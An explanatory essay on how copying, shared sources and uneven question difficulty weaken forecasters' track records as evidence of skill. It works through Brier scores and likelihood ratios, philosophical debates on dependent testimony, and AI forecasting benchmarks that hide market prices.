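# How copying and shared sources weaken the evidence in a track record

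## What does a track record show, and when are forecasters independent?

A forecaster's track record is their past forecasts and the scores those forecasts earned once the outcomes were known. People use track records to decide whom to trust. Editors return to the pollster who did well at the last election, tournament organisers look among the high scorers for their best forecasters, and researchers now score AI models in the same way. Using scores this way assumes that each one reflects work the forecaster did alone, which is often untrue because forecasters look at each other's numbers and follow the same news, and AI models learn from much of the same text. As a result, their mistakes tend to coincide, and a good score is weaker evidence about any one of them than it looks.

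### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain, written 0.7. No single outcome can prove such a forecast right or wrong, so a fair assessment needs many questions and a scoring rule. The most common rule comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. For each yes/no question, it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average over all questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

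Three invented questions show the arithmetic:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Will the mayor win re-election? | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 |
| Will the central bank raise rates? | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |

The total is 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

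When a score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance, and reports 0.7, expects a score of 0.21. Reporting certainty instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts earned the equivalent of 0.095 on the yes/no scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that frequency and repeated 0.3 would have scored 0.21. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six AI models without web search on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events. Four older Claude models scored between 0.183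 and 0.192 on the more recent questions. Those scores are well below the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5, but closer to the 0.216 earned by always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes".

### Accurate forecasts and good own judgment

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a prediction tournament that the mathematics department at York runs for football championships. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup round by 0.002. The runner-up was the head of department, who had simply submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds, match after match.

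The runner-up's record is good evidence that their next set of forecasts will be accurate, provided the bookmakers stay accurate and the runner-up keeps copying them. It is no evidence that the runner-up's own judgment (what they would forecast without seeing other people's forecasts) is good, because someone who had never watched a football match could have produced the same record.

Which of these matters depends on what information the user already has. The head of department is a useful adviser to someone who can't see the bookmaker's odds, but adds nothing for someone who can, because averaging the odds with a copy of them gives the same odds. A forecaster can add to sources the user already has only by using good judgment of their own, and even that adds little if it rests on the same facts.

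Two measures help show this difference. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, subtracts the agent's Brier score from the score of the market price at the same moment. If the market stands at 0.60, the agent says 0.80 and the event happens, the agent's edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that repeats the price gets zero. *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds* (Budescu and Chen) compares a crowd's accuracy with and without a given person. Someone who always repeats the average of the others contributes nothing by this measure, however good that average is. A good result on either measure doesn't prove that forecasters used their own judgment, since they may have copied a better source that nobody else thought to check.

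*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, found that forecasters with very accurate records tend to stay accurate, and that intelligence tests taken beforehand predict accuracy. This is a good reason to trust these forecasters' future forecasts, but weaker evidence that their accuracy comes from their own judgment. A habit of consulting good sources can last as long as a talent for forecasting, and intelligent people may also be better at choosing whom to follow.

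### Independence given the truth

Two people who both know the capital of France will agree about it even if they have never met, so agreement alone doesn't show that one copied the other.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish several meanings of independence. In the simplest sense, two people's opinions are independent if one gives no clue to the other. We should not expect competent people's opinions to be independent in this sense. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to think so too. Independence given the truth is a more useful notion. Two forecasters are independent in this sense if someone who already knows the right answer would learn nothing more about one forecast from hearing the other.

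Good forecasters can be expected to agree often even when they are independent. Suppose two forecasters answer yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no. If they are independent given the truth, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree 68% of the time without any contact, while two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. At 95% accuracy, the forecasters would agree about 90% of the time.

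Forecasters' errors can reveal whether they are independent. If these two are, then on the questions one gets wrong, the other should still be wrong only 20% of the time. If the actual figure is 60%, their errors are linked in some way.

### Three reasons why errors go together

The most obvious link between forecasters is copying. Suppose a wedding guest asks a neighbour when dinner starts, hears "seven", and tells the rest of the table "seven". If dinner is at eight, both guests are wrong, but only the neighbour made a judgment. Copying can also be partial, as when a forecaster moves an estimate halfway towards someone else's.

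A shared source weakens the evidence just as copying does, even if the forecasters have no contact. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that returns a rare false negative. Each doctor may reason perfectly well, but they all reach the wrong conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who do not influence each other are not necessarily independent. A secret ballot stops voters from copying, but they can still all be influenced by the same witness, the concepts and methods they all learned, or the heat in the room. Training data shared by several AI models is another common source.

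Errors also coincide when some questions are hard for everyone. Two strangers doing the same crossword will probably leave the same obscure clue blank. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for NASA, which hoped that a majority vote among several separately written programs would override the bugs in individual programs. They give the example of two coins tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would come up tails on 25% of tosses. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%.

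One percentage point is small because the two conditions hardly differ. Suppose instead that each forecaster has a 5% chance of error on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. Each is then wrong on 25% of questions overall, and if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.25%. In fact both are wrong on 10.25%, and when one is wrong the other is wrong 41% of the time, even though neither knows of the other. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the excess in shared errors equals the variance in difficulty across questions, so it is zero only when every question is equally hard.

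This problem arises almost automatically with probability forecasts. An event with a true chance of 0.7 doesn't happen three times in ten, and when it doesn't happen, every forecaster who correctly said 0.7 gets the same penalty of 0.49.

Hard questions and shared sources overlap, since misleading public evidence makes a question hard for everyone who relies on it. Copying differs more clearly from both. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that if no opinion influences another, opinions become independent once the analyst holds fixed everything that affects more than one of them, such as the evidence in circulation, the difficulty of the question, and the weather. If one forecaster copies another, their opinions remain dependent even with those influences held fixed. In practice nobody can list all the common influences, so a raw count of shared errors shows that forecasters are dependent without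 showing why.

### How much a record should change an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a track record is as evidence. It is the probability of that record if the forecaster is skilled, divided by its probability if the forecaster is not. A ratio of 1 means the record does not help tell the two cases apart.

Suppose skilled forecasters get 80% of yes/no questions right and unskilled ones, who guess, get 50%. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A record of eight right out of ten multiplies the odds by 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9. The final odds also depend on how common skill was to begin with. If one forecaster in ten is skilled, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the record moves them to 6.9 to 9. That is a probability of about 43%, so the forecaster is still more likely to be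 a lucky guesser. A second run of eight out of ten raises the combined multiplier to about 47 and the probability to 84%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election may provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that an unskilled forecaster can only guess. An unskilled forecaster who can copy a better one will produce good records more often, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

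### Why short records mostly measure luck

Real differences in skill are usually smaller than the gap between 80% and 50% accuracy. If skilled forecasters get 60% right, a record of six out of ten yields a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and it takes sixty out of a hundred to reach 7.5. Budescu and Chen illustrate this with a stock market that rises on 60% of days. Someone who predicts a rise every day has a 37% chance of being right on five or fewer of ten days.

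Brier scores have the same weakness, and MacKay explains why. Suppose every event has a true chance of 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 each time and always scores 0.25. A rival who says 0.6 or 0.4 at random scores 0.16 on some questions and 0.36 on others, averaging 0.26. The rival's lack of skill adds 0.01 to the average score, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.1 in either direction. Luck's effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 100 questions to fall to 0.01. Over 100 questions, the rival still beats the perfect forecaster about 16% of the time, and over 400, about 2%.

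Large tournaments make this worse. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions. Head to head, a forecaster whose typical error is ten points outscores one whose typical error is fifteen only about three times in four. Aldous then entered 300 contestants with typical errors spread evenly from zero to thirty points. The winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while the weaker contestants' scores varied more and a few beat the best by luck. The effect fades when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also notes that the simulation treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real contestants who judge the same evidence probably err in the same direction.

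Estimates of how many questions are enough differ, mainly because they concern skill gaps of different sizes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates that picking out exceptionally accurate people requires around 100 questions, which took that project nine months. According to the blog post *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, even a fairly large gap in skill produces a statistically significant difference less than half the time over 100 questions, and correlated questions make the gap harder to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market price with 80% reliability takes about 350 resolved questions, and an edge of 0.01 about four times as many. It therefore makes sense that *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines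 forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others across many questions, usually adjusted for the questions' difficulty.

Asking more questions reduces only the effect of luck on a forecaster's score. If York's head of department had submitted the bookmakers' odds for 400 matches instead of 64, luck would have affected the score far less, but we would still have learned nothing from it about the head's own judgment of football.

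## How much less does a good score tell us if the forecaster may have copied?

A good score is evidence of skill only if an unskilled forecaster would have had trouble earning it, and copying makes a good score much easier to earn. The evidence weakens more when unskilled forecasters copy more often or from better sources. The examples below use invented numbers to show the size of the effect.

### One good record

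Suppose forecasters answer 20 yes/no questions. Using their own judgment, skilled forecasters get 80% right and unskilled ones get 55%. A public source, such as a betting market, favours the right answer 80% of the time. One forecaster gets 16 right.

If nobody copies, each correct answer multiplies the odds of skill by 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. Sixteen correct answers raise the odds about 401-fold and four misses cut them about 26-fold, so the whole record raises them about 15.7-fold.

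Now suppose unskilled forecasters copy the source on a random 60% of questions and use their own judgment on the rest. They are right on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 70% of questions. A correct answer multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a miss by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The same score of 16 out of 20 favours skill by about 1.7 to 1. If unskilled forecasters copy every answer, they are right 80% of the time, just like skilled ones, so the ratio is 1.

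The last column of this table assumes that one forecaster in ten is skilled:

| Share of answers the unskilled copy | Their accuracy | Their chance of exactly 16 right | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a forecaster with 16 right is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 1.4% | 15.7 | 64% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 5.2% | 4.2 | 32% |
| 60% | 70% | 13.0% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 80% | 21.8% | 1 | 10% |

For the general formula, let *p* be the accuracy of skilled forecasters, *u* the unaided accuracy of unskilled ones, *s* the accuracy of the source and *c* the share of answers that the unskilled copy. Their accuracy with copying is

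*q* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*

and a record of *k* right out of *n* has the likelihood ratio

(*p*/*q*)^*k* × ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))^(*n* − *k*).

As well as independent questions, the formula assumes that forecasters don't choose which answers to copy according to difficulty.

If the source is better than the skilled forecasters, a very high score can be evidence against skill. With a source that is right 90% of the time, a full copier is about twice as likely as a skilled forecaster to get exactly 18 out of 20. The market price was better than the forecasters in *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents. It had a Brier score of 0.176, while the best of four AI models scored 0.217 (lower is better). An agent that repeated the price would have beaten all four models, and averaging the models' forecasts with the price didn't improve on the price alone.

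### Why a longer record may not help

Asking more questions helps against partial copying. If unskilled forecasters copy 60% of their answers, an 80% success rate on about 107 questions provides as much evidence of skill as the same rate on 20 questions when nobody copies. If they copy every answer from a source as good as the skilled forecasters, no number of questions is enough to tell the two groups apart.

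In practice an observer rarely knows who copies. Suppose a quarter of unskilled forecasters copy everything and the others copy nothing. The chance that an unskilled forecaster gets 16 right is then 0.25 × 21.8% + 0.75 × 1.4%, or about 6.5%, and the likelihood ratio is 3.4. If every unskilled forecaster copied a quarter of their answers instead, the ratio would be 5.1. The total amount of copying is the same, but it weakens the evidence more when a few people do all of it. When a quarter of the unskilled copy everything, the ratio can never exceed 4, because that quarter will match the skilled however many questions they answer.

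Foster and Young (2008) describe a similar problem with fund managers in *The Hedge Fund Game*. They show that unskilled managers can mimic the performance of skilled ones, even without copying anyone. Results alone don't reveal how a manager produced them, so it is extremely hard to design a pay scheme that separates skilled from unskilled managers unless investors know their strategies.

### Published models of ability and imitation

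Researchers who study exams have built models much like the formula above. They start from item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. *Detecting test cheating using a Deterministic, gated item response theory model* treats a student's results as a mixture of true proficiency and cheating, and estimates the two separately. Gönülateş and Kortemeyer (2015), in *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework*, model each student's tendencies to copy and to guess, as well as ability. Adding these traits improved the estimates of ability, and the traits corresponded to students' reports of their own behaviour. Copying affected first attempts at homework more than guessing did.

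An earlier simulation, *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014), added copied and guessed answers to exam data. The estimates of ability held up well until more than two thirds of the answers were copied or guessed. This offers limited reassurance about individuals, because the simulation spread copying and guessing indiscriminately across students. A record misleads most about an individual when some students copy and others don't, or when weak students copy from strong ones, and the paper suggests that a better model would use one of these patterns.

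Economists have studied what an observer should conclude when forecasters imitate others to look able. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) re-examines a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and employers judge their ability from their decisions and the outcome. Able managers have useful private information, and the others have only noise. Sometimes the second manager does best to follow the first, whatever their own information suggests. The second decision then reveals nothing about the second manager, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1, and employers who understand this will not think better of them even if the investment pays off.

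Ottaviani and Sørensen show that managers can imitate in this way even when their information is independent given the truth. Scharfstein and Stein had argued that managers would do so only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes, but this holds only in a special case.

Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, study someone who wants to hire a good election forecaster and knows that bad ones will try to look good. Both kinds learn more as the election approaches, but the good ones learn faster. Suppose each new piece of evidence points the right way 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one, and each predicts whatever most of their evidence favours. After five pieces they are right 94% and 68% of the time. After 101 pieces they are right almost 100% and 98% of the time, so a correct late prediction reveals very little about which kind made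 it. Under the model's assumptions, the best simple test judges a single prediction made when the gap in accuracy is widest. A bad forecaster who can copy a well-informed public source would close that gap sooner.

Copying by some forecasters also lowers the value of honest records. In the 20-question example, a skilled forecaster who has never copied gets credit of only 1.7 to 1, because the observer can't rule out copying. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, after it introduced an AI tool that made tailored cover letters easy to write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The correlation also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't see who had used it. Employers began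 to rely more on workers' past records on the site.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate what would happen if letters carried no information about ability. In their simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of hiring for coding jobs, so they don't carry over directly to forecasting, but in both settings strong candidates lose their advantage when weak ones can easily produce the same work.

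### Twenty good records from one lucky source

An observer who overlooks copying can make a much larger error when judging several records than when judging one. Suppose a tipster answers ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin. The chance of getting eight or more right is 56/1024, or about 5.5%. If 20 people copy the tipster's answers, there is about a 5.5% chance that all 20 get eight or more right, and otherwise none do.

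If the 20 people toss their own coins instead, we can expect about one of them to look good, and the chance that all 20 do is effectively zero. The average number of good records is 1.1 in both cases, but copying makes the good records appear together, so they look far more convincing.

Suppose the tipster gets exactly eight right. The 20 records contain only ten separate answers, all from the tipster, so together they are worth no more than one record as evidence of the tipster's skill, and they are no evidence of the followers' own judgment. An observer who doesn't know about the copying might compare the possibility that all 20 people are skilled, with 80% accuracy, with the possibility that all 20 are guessing. Each record favours skill by 6.9 to 1, as before, so the observer would multiply 20 such ratios together and get about 55 quadrillion to 1, enough to outweigh almost any initial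 doubt.

League tables have the same problem even when the source is good. Imagine 100 forecasters answering 20 questions:

- 10 are skilled and get 80% right on average.
- 60 are unskilled, work alone and get 55% right on average.
- 30 are unskilled and copy every answer from one source that is right 80% of the time.

About two of the skilled forecasters will usually score 18 or more, along with almost none of the 60 who work alone. In roughly four seasons out of five, the source scores below 18, and nearly everyone in this top group is skilled. In the other seasons, the source reaches 18 and so do all 30 copiers. The top group then has about 32 members, of whom only 6% are skilled, compared with 10% of the whole league.

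Someone who hires five people from that group, hoping their mistakes will cancel out, will probably get the same view five times. Thirty identical scores would look suspicious, but partial copying spreads the scores out and makes the cluster harder to notice.

### What a copier's record still predicts

A copier's forecasts stay accurate as long as the source lasts, so an observer who mistakes copying for skill may not find out. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled, and the unskilled copy everything from the source that is right 80% of the time. An observer who ignores copying sees 16 correct answers out of 20, concludes that the forecaster is 94% likely to be skilled, and expects about 15.7 correct answers on the next 20 questions. The true expectation is 16, so the forecasts should do about as well as the observer expects, giving no reason to reconsider.

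Suppose the source shuts down. We couldn't tell from the record whether the forecaster was skilled, so the chance of that is still 50%. The true expected score drops to 13.5 correct answers out of 20, or to 11 if the forecaster is a copier. The other copiers become less accurate at the same time, so replacing one with another doesn't help.

A change of subject can do the same damage. The head of department at York who submitted bookmakers' odds would have had no odds to copy for a match between two school teams. Sometimes the source still publishes, but its answers on the new subject are no better than coin tosses. A full copier then gets 50% right, which is worse than the 55% they would get alone. Someone good at finding sources might lose less accuracy, but only if a good source exists for the new subject.

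An expert's reputation can attract the information that sustains it. *An informational Ponzi-scheme* (Silva, 2020) models "experts" who have no ability or knowledge of their own. Clients come to them because they claim to have knowledge, and the experts use the clients' inside information to support that claim. Such experts can keep their reputation permanently, even if clients are rational and have unlimited data on past predictions. By the same logic, such an expert would have nothing to offer on a subject if clients brought no information about it.

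### What happens when the source is withdrawn

AI forecasters allow a direct test, because researchers can hide a source from them and ask the same questions again. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues did this with prices from the prediction market Polymarket in *Do Your Own Research* (2026). They tested four models from Anthropic and Google and two versions of a smaller open model, one of which they had trained to forecast. When the models could look up the market price, their Brier scores were between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the scores of the four larger models by 0.055 to 0.075, and those of the smaller ones by about 0.04.

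On the full set of 265 test questions without prices, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, both slightly worse than always answering 0.5. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain. Still, a user who knew only the scores with prices would have badly overestimated how well these models could forecast without them. Removing prices also worsened the larger models' scores more than the smaller models', so the ranking can depend on which models see the price.

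Losing access to the market price hurts a forecaster much less if it has other good sources. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that searches the news. On questions taken from prediction markets, it scored 0.075 with the market price and 0.085 without it, both better than the 0.096 scored by the price alone. But this test had only 76 questions, and the system did worse than the market on a larger, harder set. Alur and colleagues also warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability that matter on questions without a market.

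A test that hides the price can understate how much a model relies on other people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that these forecasts may also reach a model through its training data or search results.

The calculations above also assume that a forecaster's own judgment stays the same while they copy, but copying may weaken it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to an AI model scored 48% higher on practice problems. In a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. Students who used a more restricted AI tutor did not show this loss.

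There is weaker evidence that experienced professionals can lose skill too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If relying on a source weakens a forecaster's own judgment, even a record from before the copying began will overstate how well that forecaster would do alone now.

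## Should agreement between people who share a source count, and do people discount it?

The calculations so far gave no credit for copying, because anyone can repeat an answer. That may be unfair to a forecaster who chooses carefully whom to copy and when. Philosophers have argued over the closely related question of whether a listener should become more confident in an expert's opinion when a second expert, who relies on the first, agrees with it.

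### A guru and his followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He shows a problem with counting the experts on each side by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them. Alexandra (2014) explains that a listener who is also swayed by the followers counts the same evidence twice.

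Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Call the claim H, the first expert X and the second Y. Once the listener knows that X believes H, learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

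According to Goldman, Y might meet this condition either by bypassing X altogether, as a second eyewitness does, or by listening to X's reasons and looking for objections that X missed.

The invented figures below compare four forecasters with a source that is right on 80% of yes/no questions. The last column is for a listener who started with no view either way.

| Forecaster | Gives the source's answer when it is right | Gives the source's answer when it is wrong | Forecaster's accuracy | Chance that an answer they share is right |
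|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind copier | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Careless copier | 84% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| Selective copier | 90% | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| Independent forecaster | 80% | 20% | 80% | 94% |

The selective copier tries to copy the source only when the source is right. It copies 90% of the source's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and this ratio of 1.5 passes Goldman's test. The copier is no more accurate than the source but still helps a listener who already has the source's answers. A listener who always gives those answers an 80% chance of being right has a Brier score of 0.16. Giving them an 86% chance when the copier agrees and 50% when it disagrees improves the score to 0.143.

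Goldman concludes that a group's size means little unless the listener knows how its members formed their views. A small group can provide stronger evidence than a large one if its members are more reliable and depend less on each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners who don't know how the members formed their views should assume independence until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees because people in the same field often take their lead from the same few colleagues, and his caution seems right for forecasters too.

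Goldman also thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence for choosing between experts, but a layperson can't distinguish the guru from a follower by their records alone.

### Choosing whom to follow

Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that a dependent opinion can sometimes add evidence. Alves and Posselt explain the reasoning in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a review of the debate in Portuguese. Some people repeat a meteorologist's predictions because they know the meteorologist has done well in the past. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists. A listener who discovers that sensible people trust the meteorologist has a reason to trust the forecast more. Coady objects that Goldman's argument leaves out this change in the listener's opinion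 of the source.

Suppose half of all sources are right 80% of the time and the other half 50%, and a listener can't tell which kind a given source is. The listener should give the source's answer a 65% chance of being right. Now suppose a forecaster who judges sources well adopts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If the listener learns that this forecaster has adopted the source, the chance that the source is good rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that its answer is right rises from 65% to 72.5%.

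This forecaster meets Goldman's condition without checking any answers. Good sources provide a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so the forecaster repeats about 67% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Much of the disagreement between Goldman and Coady seems to come from what they assume about the listener. Goldman's example works if the listener already knows how reliable the guru is, while Coady's works if the listener is still unsure.

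However, a forecaster deserves only limited credit for choosing a good source. Once the listener knows that the forecaster has adopted the source, their agreement with it on the next hundred questions adds no evidence. A second follower adds evidence only if they judged the source independently rather than copying the first follower's choice.

### Checking what one copies

In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey argues that when people depend on a source autonomously, their agreement adds support even if they have no other basis for the opinion. As Alves and Posselt explain, such people assess the source's reliability, watch for evidence against its claims and compare those claims with what they already believe. Blind followers accept everything the source tells them, as a very young child believes its parents. Their agreement adds nothing, but in Lackey's view this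 is because they don't form beliefs rationally, and so are not the expert's equals to begin with.

Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, agrees that checking can matter but explains its value differently. Before hearing the second opinion, the listener should ask how predictable it is, given the first. If the second person was certain to agree, the agreement adds nothing.

Barnett's example is a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth, who gets five out of every six answers right. If Chad double-checks each answer but never changes one, his agreement adds nothing, however conscientious he is. If he instead corrects half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, an answer they share is about 91% likely to be right, up from 83% for Beth's answer alone. If Chad worked alone and was as good as Beth, the figure would be 96%.

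Careful monitoring therefore counts only if it makes Chad more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. According to Alves and Posselt, Lackey also thinks it matters that people take responsibility for what they assert. By Barnett's standard, this matters only if it makes them less likely to repeat mistakes.

A follower can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure that he will agree with her, and he is right more often than not, but his answer is no use to anyone who has seen Beth's. Like the careless copier in the table, he departs from his source for reasons unrelated to the truth.

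Barnett also considers a case in which Chad checks Beth's general reliability before copying her, much like Coady's followers of the meteorologist. If the listener already knows that Chad approved of Beth, his matching answer adds no further evidence, and his approval would be just as useful if he had missed the exam.

Barnett's main objection to Lackey is a case in which nobody copies anyone. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, and one person, Dawn, judges it by their head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time. Everyone is rational and never misapplies their method, so they are all equally reliable. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is female is still 50%, because the millions were bound to agree with each other.

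People misapply methods and misread reports, so a second person who uses the same evidence usually adds some information. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) calculates how much for two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a storm. Each weather report is right 80% of the time, and the figures imply that each friend also passes on its forecast correctly 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, Alex's prediction raises the chance of a storm to 68%. Jessie's prediction then raises it to 82% if she used a separate weather report, but only to 76% if she used the same one.

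Jessie's agreement helps in the second case because it raises the chance that Alex understood the report. It can't correct an error in the report itself. If a thousand more friends relied on that report, their answers could show beyond doubt what it predicted, but the chance of a storm would never rise above 80%.

### Evidence of selective copying

An observer can't tell from a score alone whether a forecaster copies selectively, since the blind copier and the selective copier in the table both get 80% right. Barnett describes someone who asks three friends, each working separately, and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right 80% of the time, this person is right about 90% of the time. That is the best record in the group, but a listener who has already heard from all three friends learns nothing from this person's answers.

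The observer therefore needs the source's forecasts as they stood when the forecaster answered, including those the forecaster rejected. The observer can then compare how often the forecaster agreed with the source when the source was right and when it was wrong. Over 100 questions, we would expect the selective copier to repeat 72 of the source's 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, and the careless copier to repeat about 67 and 17. A record that exactly matches the first pattern favours selective copying over careless copying by about 90 to 1. With only 20 questions, the ratio would typically be about 2.5 to 1, because the source would have made only about four mistakes.

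This comparison can mislead if the source publishes probabilities. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answers when she is most confident and works out the rest himself. Only the answers he works out himself can add evidence. An observer who ignored Beth's confidence might credit Chad with spotting which of her answers to trust, even though Beth had written her confidence next to each answer.

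To see the size of this error, suppose a source is 95% confident in its answers to half the questions and 65% confident in the rest, and is right at those rates. A follower copies all the 95% answers and tosses a coin on the other questions. This follower repeats 80% of the source's right answers and only 56% of its wrong ones, which looks like selective copying. But a listener who knows the source's confidence in each answer learns nothing more from the follower. The observer should therefore compare only forecasts on which the source was equally confident.

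Skill at choosing sources takes longer to demonstrate. Someone who follows one source for 100 questions has made a single choice, which may have been lucky. The observer also needs to know which other sources were available and how well they did.

### When a dependent report is worth more

Sometimes a report is better evidence because its author saw someone else's report. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove that this can happen when the listener has heard only some of the reports or when the reports contradict each other.

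Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, give a numerical example and test it with a story about a plane crash. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage was the cause, which is as likely as not beforehand. Each makes mistakes 20% of the time when working alone. If Bailey sees Campbell's report first, her error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right and rises to 40% when Campbell is wrong. The chance of sabotage then depends on what the listener has heard:

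| Reports heard | Bailey saw Campbell's report | Bailey worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey says sabotage | 84% | 80% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says not | 60% | 50% |
| Both say sabotage | 90% | 94% |

In the first row, Campbell is right 80% of the time, so his report usually helps Bailey, and her conclusion reflects some of his work as well as her own. In the second row, Bailey has read Campbell's conclusion and rejected it. She would do this 60% of the time when he was wrong but only 10% of the time when he was right, so her disagreement is evidence against his conclusion. When they agree, her report is weaker evidence than an independent one, because Campbell may have led her to make the same mistake.

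With these starting error rates, dependence helps in the first two rows only if seeing Campbell's report makes Bailey more accurate overall. If she copied it blindly, she would still be right 80% of the time, and the two would never disagree.

The same reasoning applies to a good selective copier. Suppose a forecaster repeats 95% of the right answers from a source that is right 80% of the time, and 50% of the wrong ones. This forecaster is right on 86% of all questions and on about 71% of those where they disagree with the source. An independent forecaster with the same overall accuracy would be right in only about 61% of their disagreements with the source. A listener who has the source's answers therefore learns most from the selective copier's rejections.

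Dependence can even make agreement more valuable, but only if people tend not to make the same mistakes. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six but never wrong together, perhaps because each is strong where the other is weak. If they agree, their answer must be right. If they were equally accurate but independent, an answer they agreed on would have a 4% chance of being wrong.

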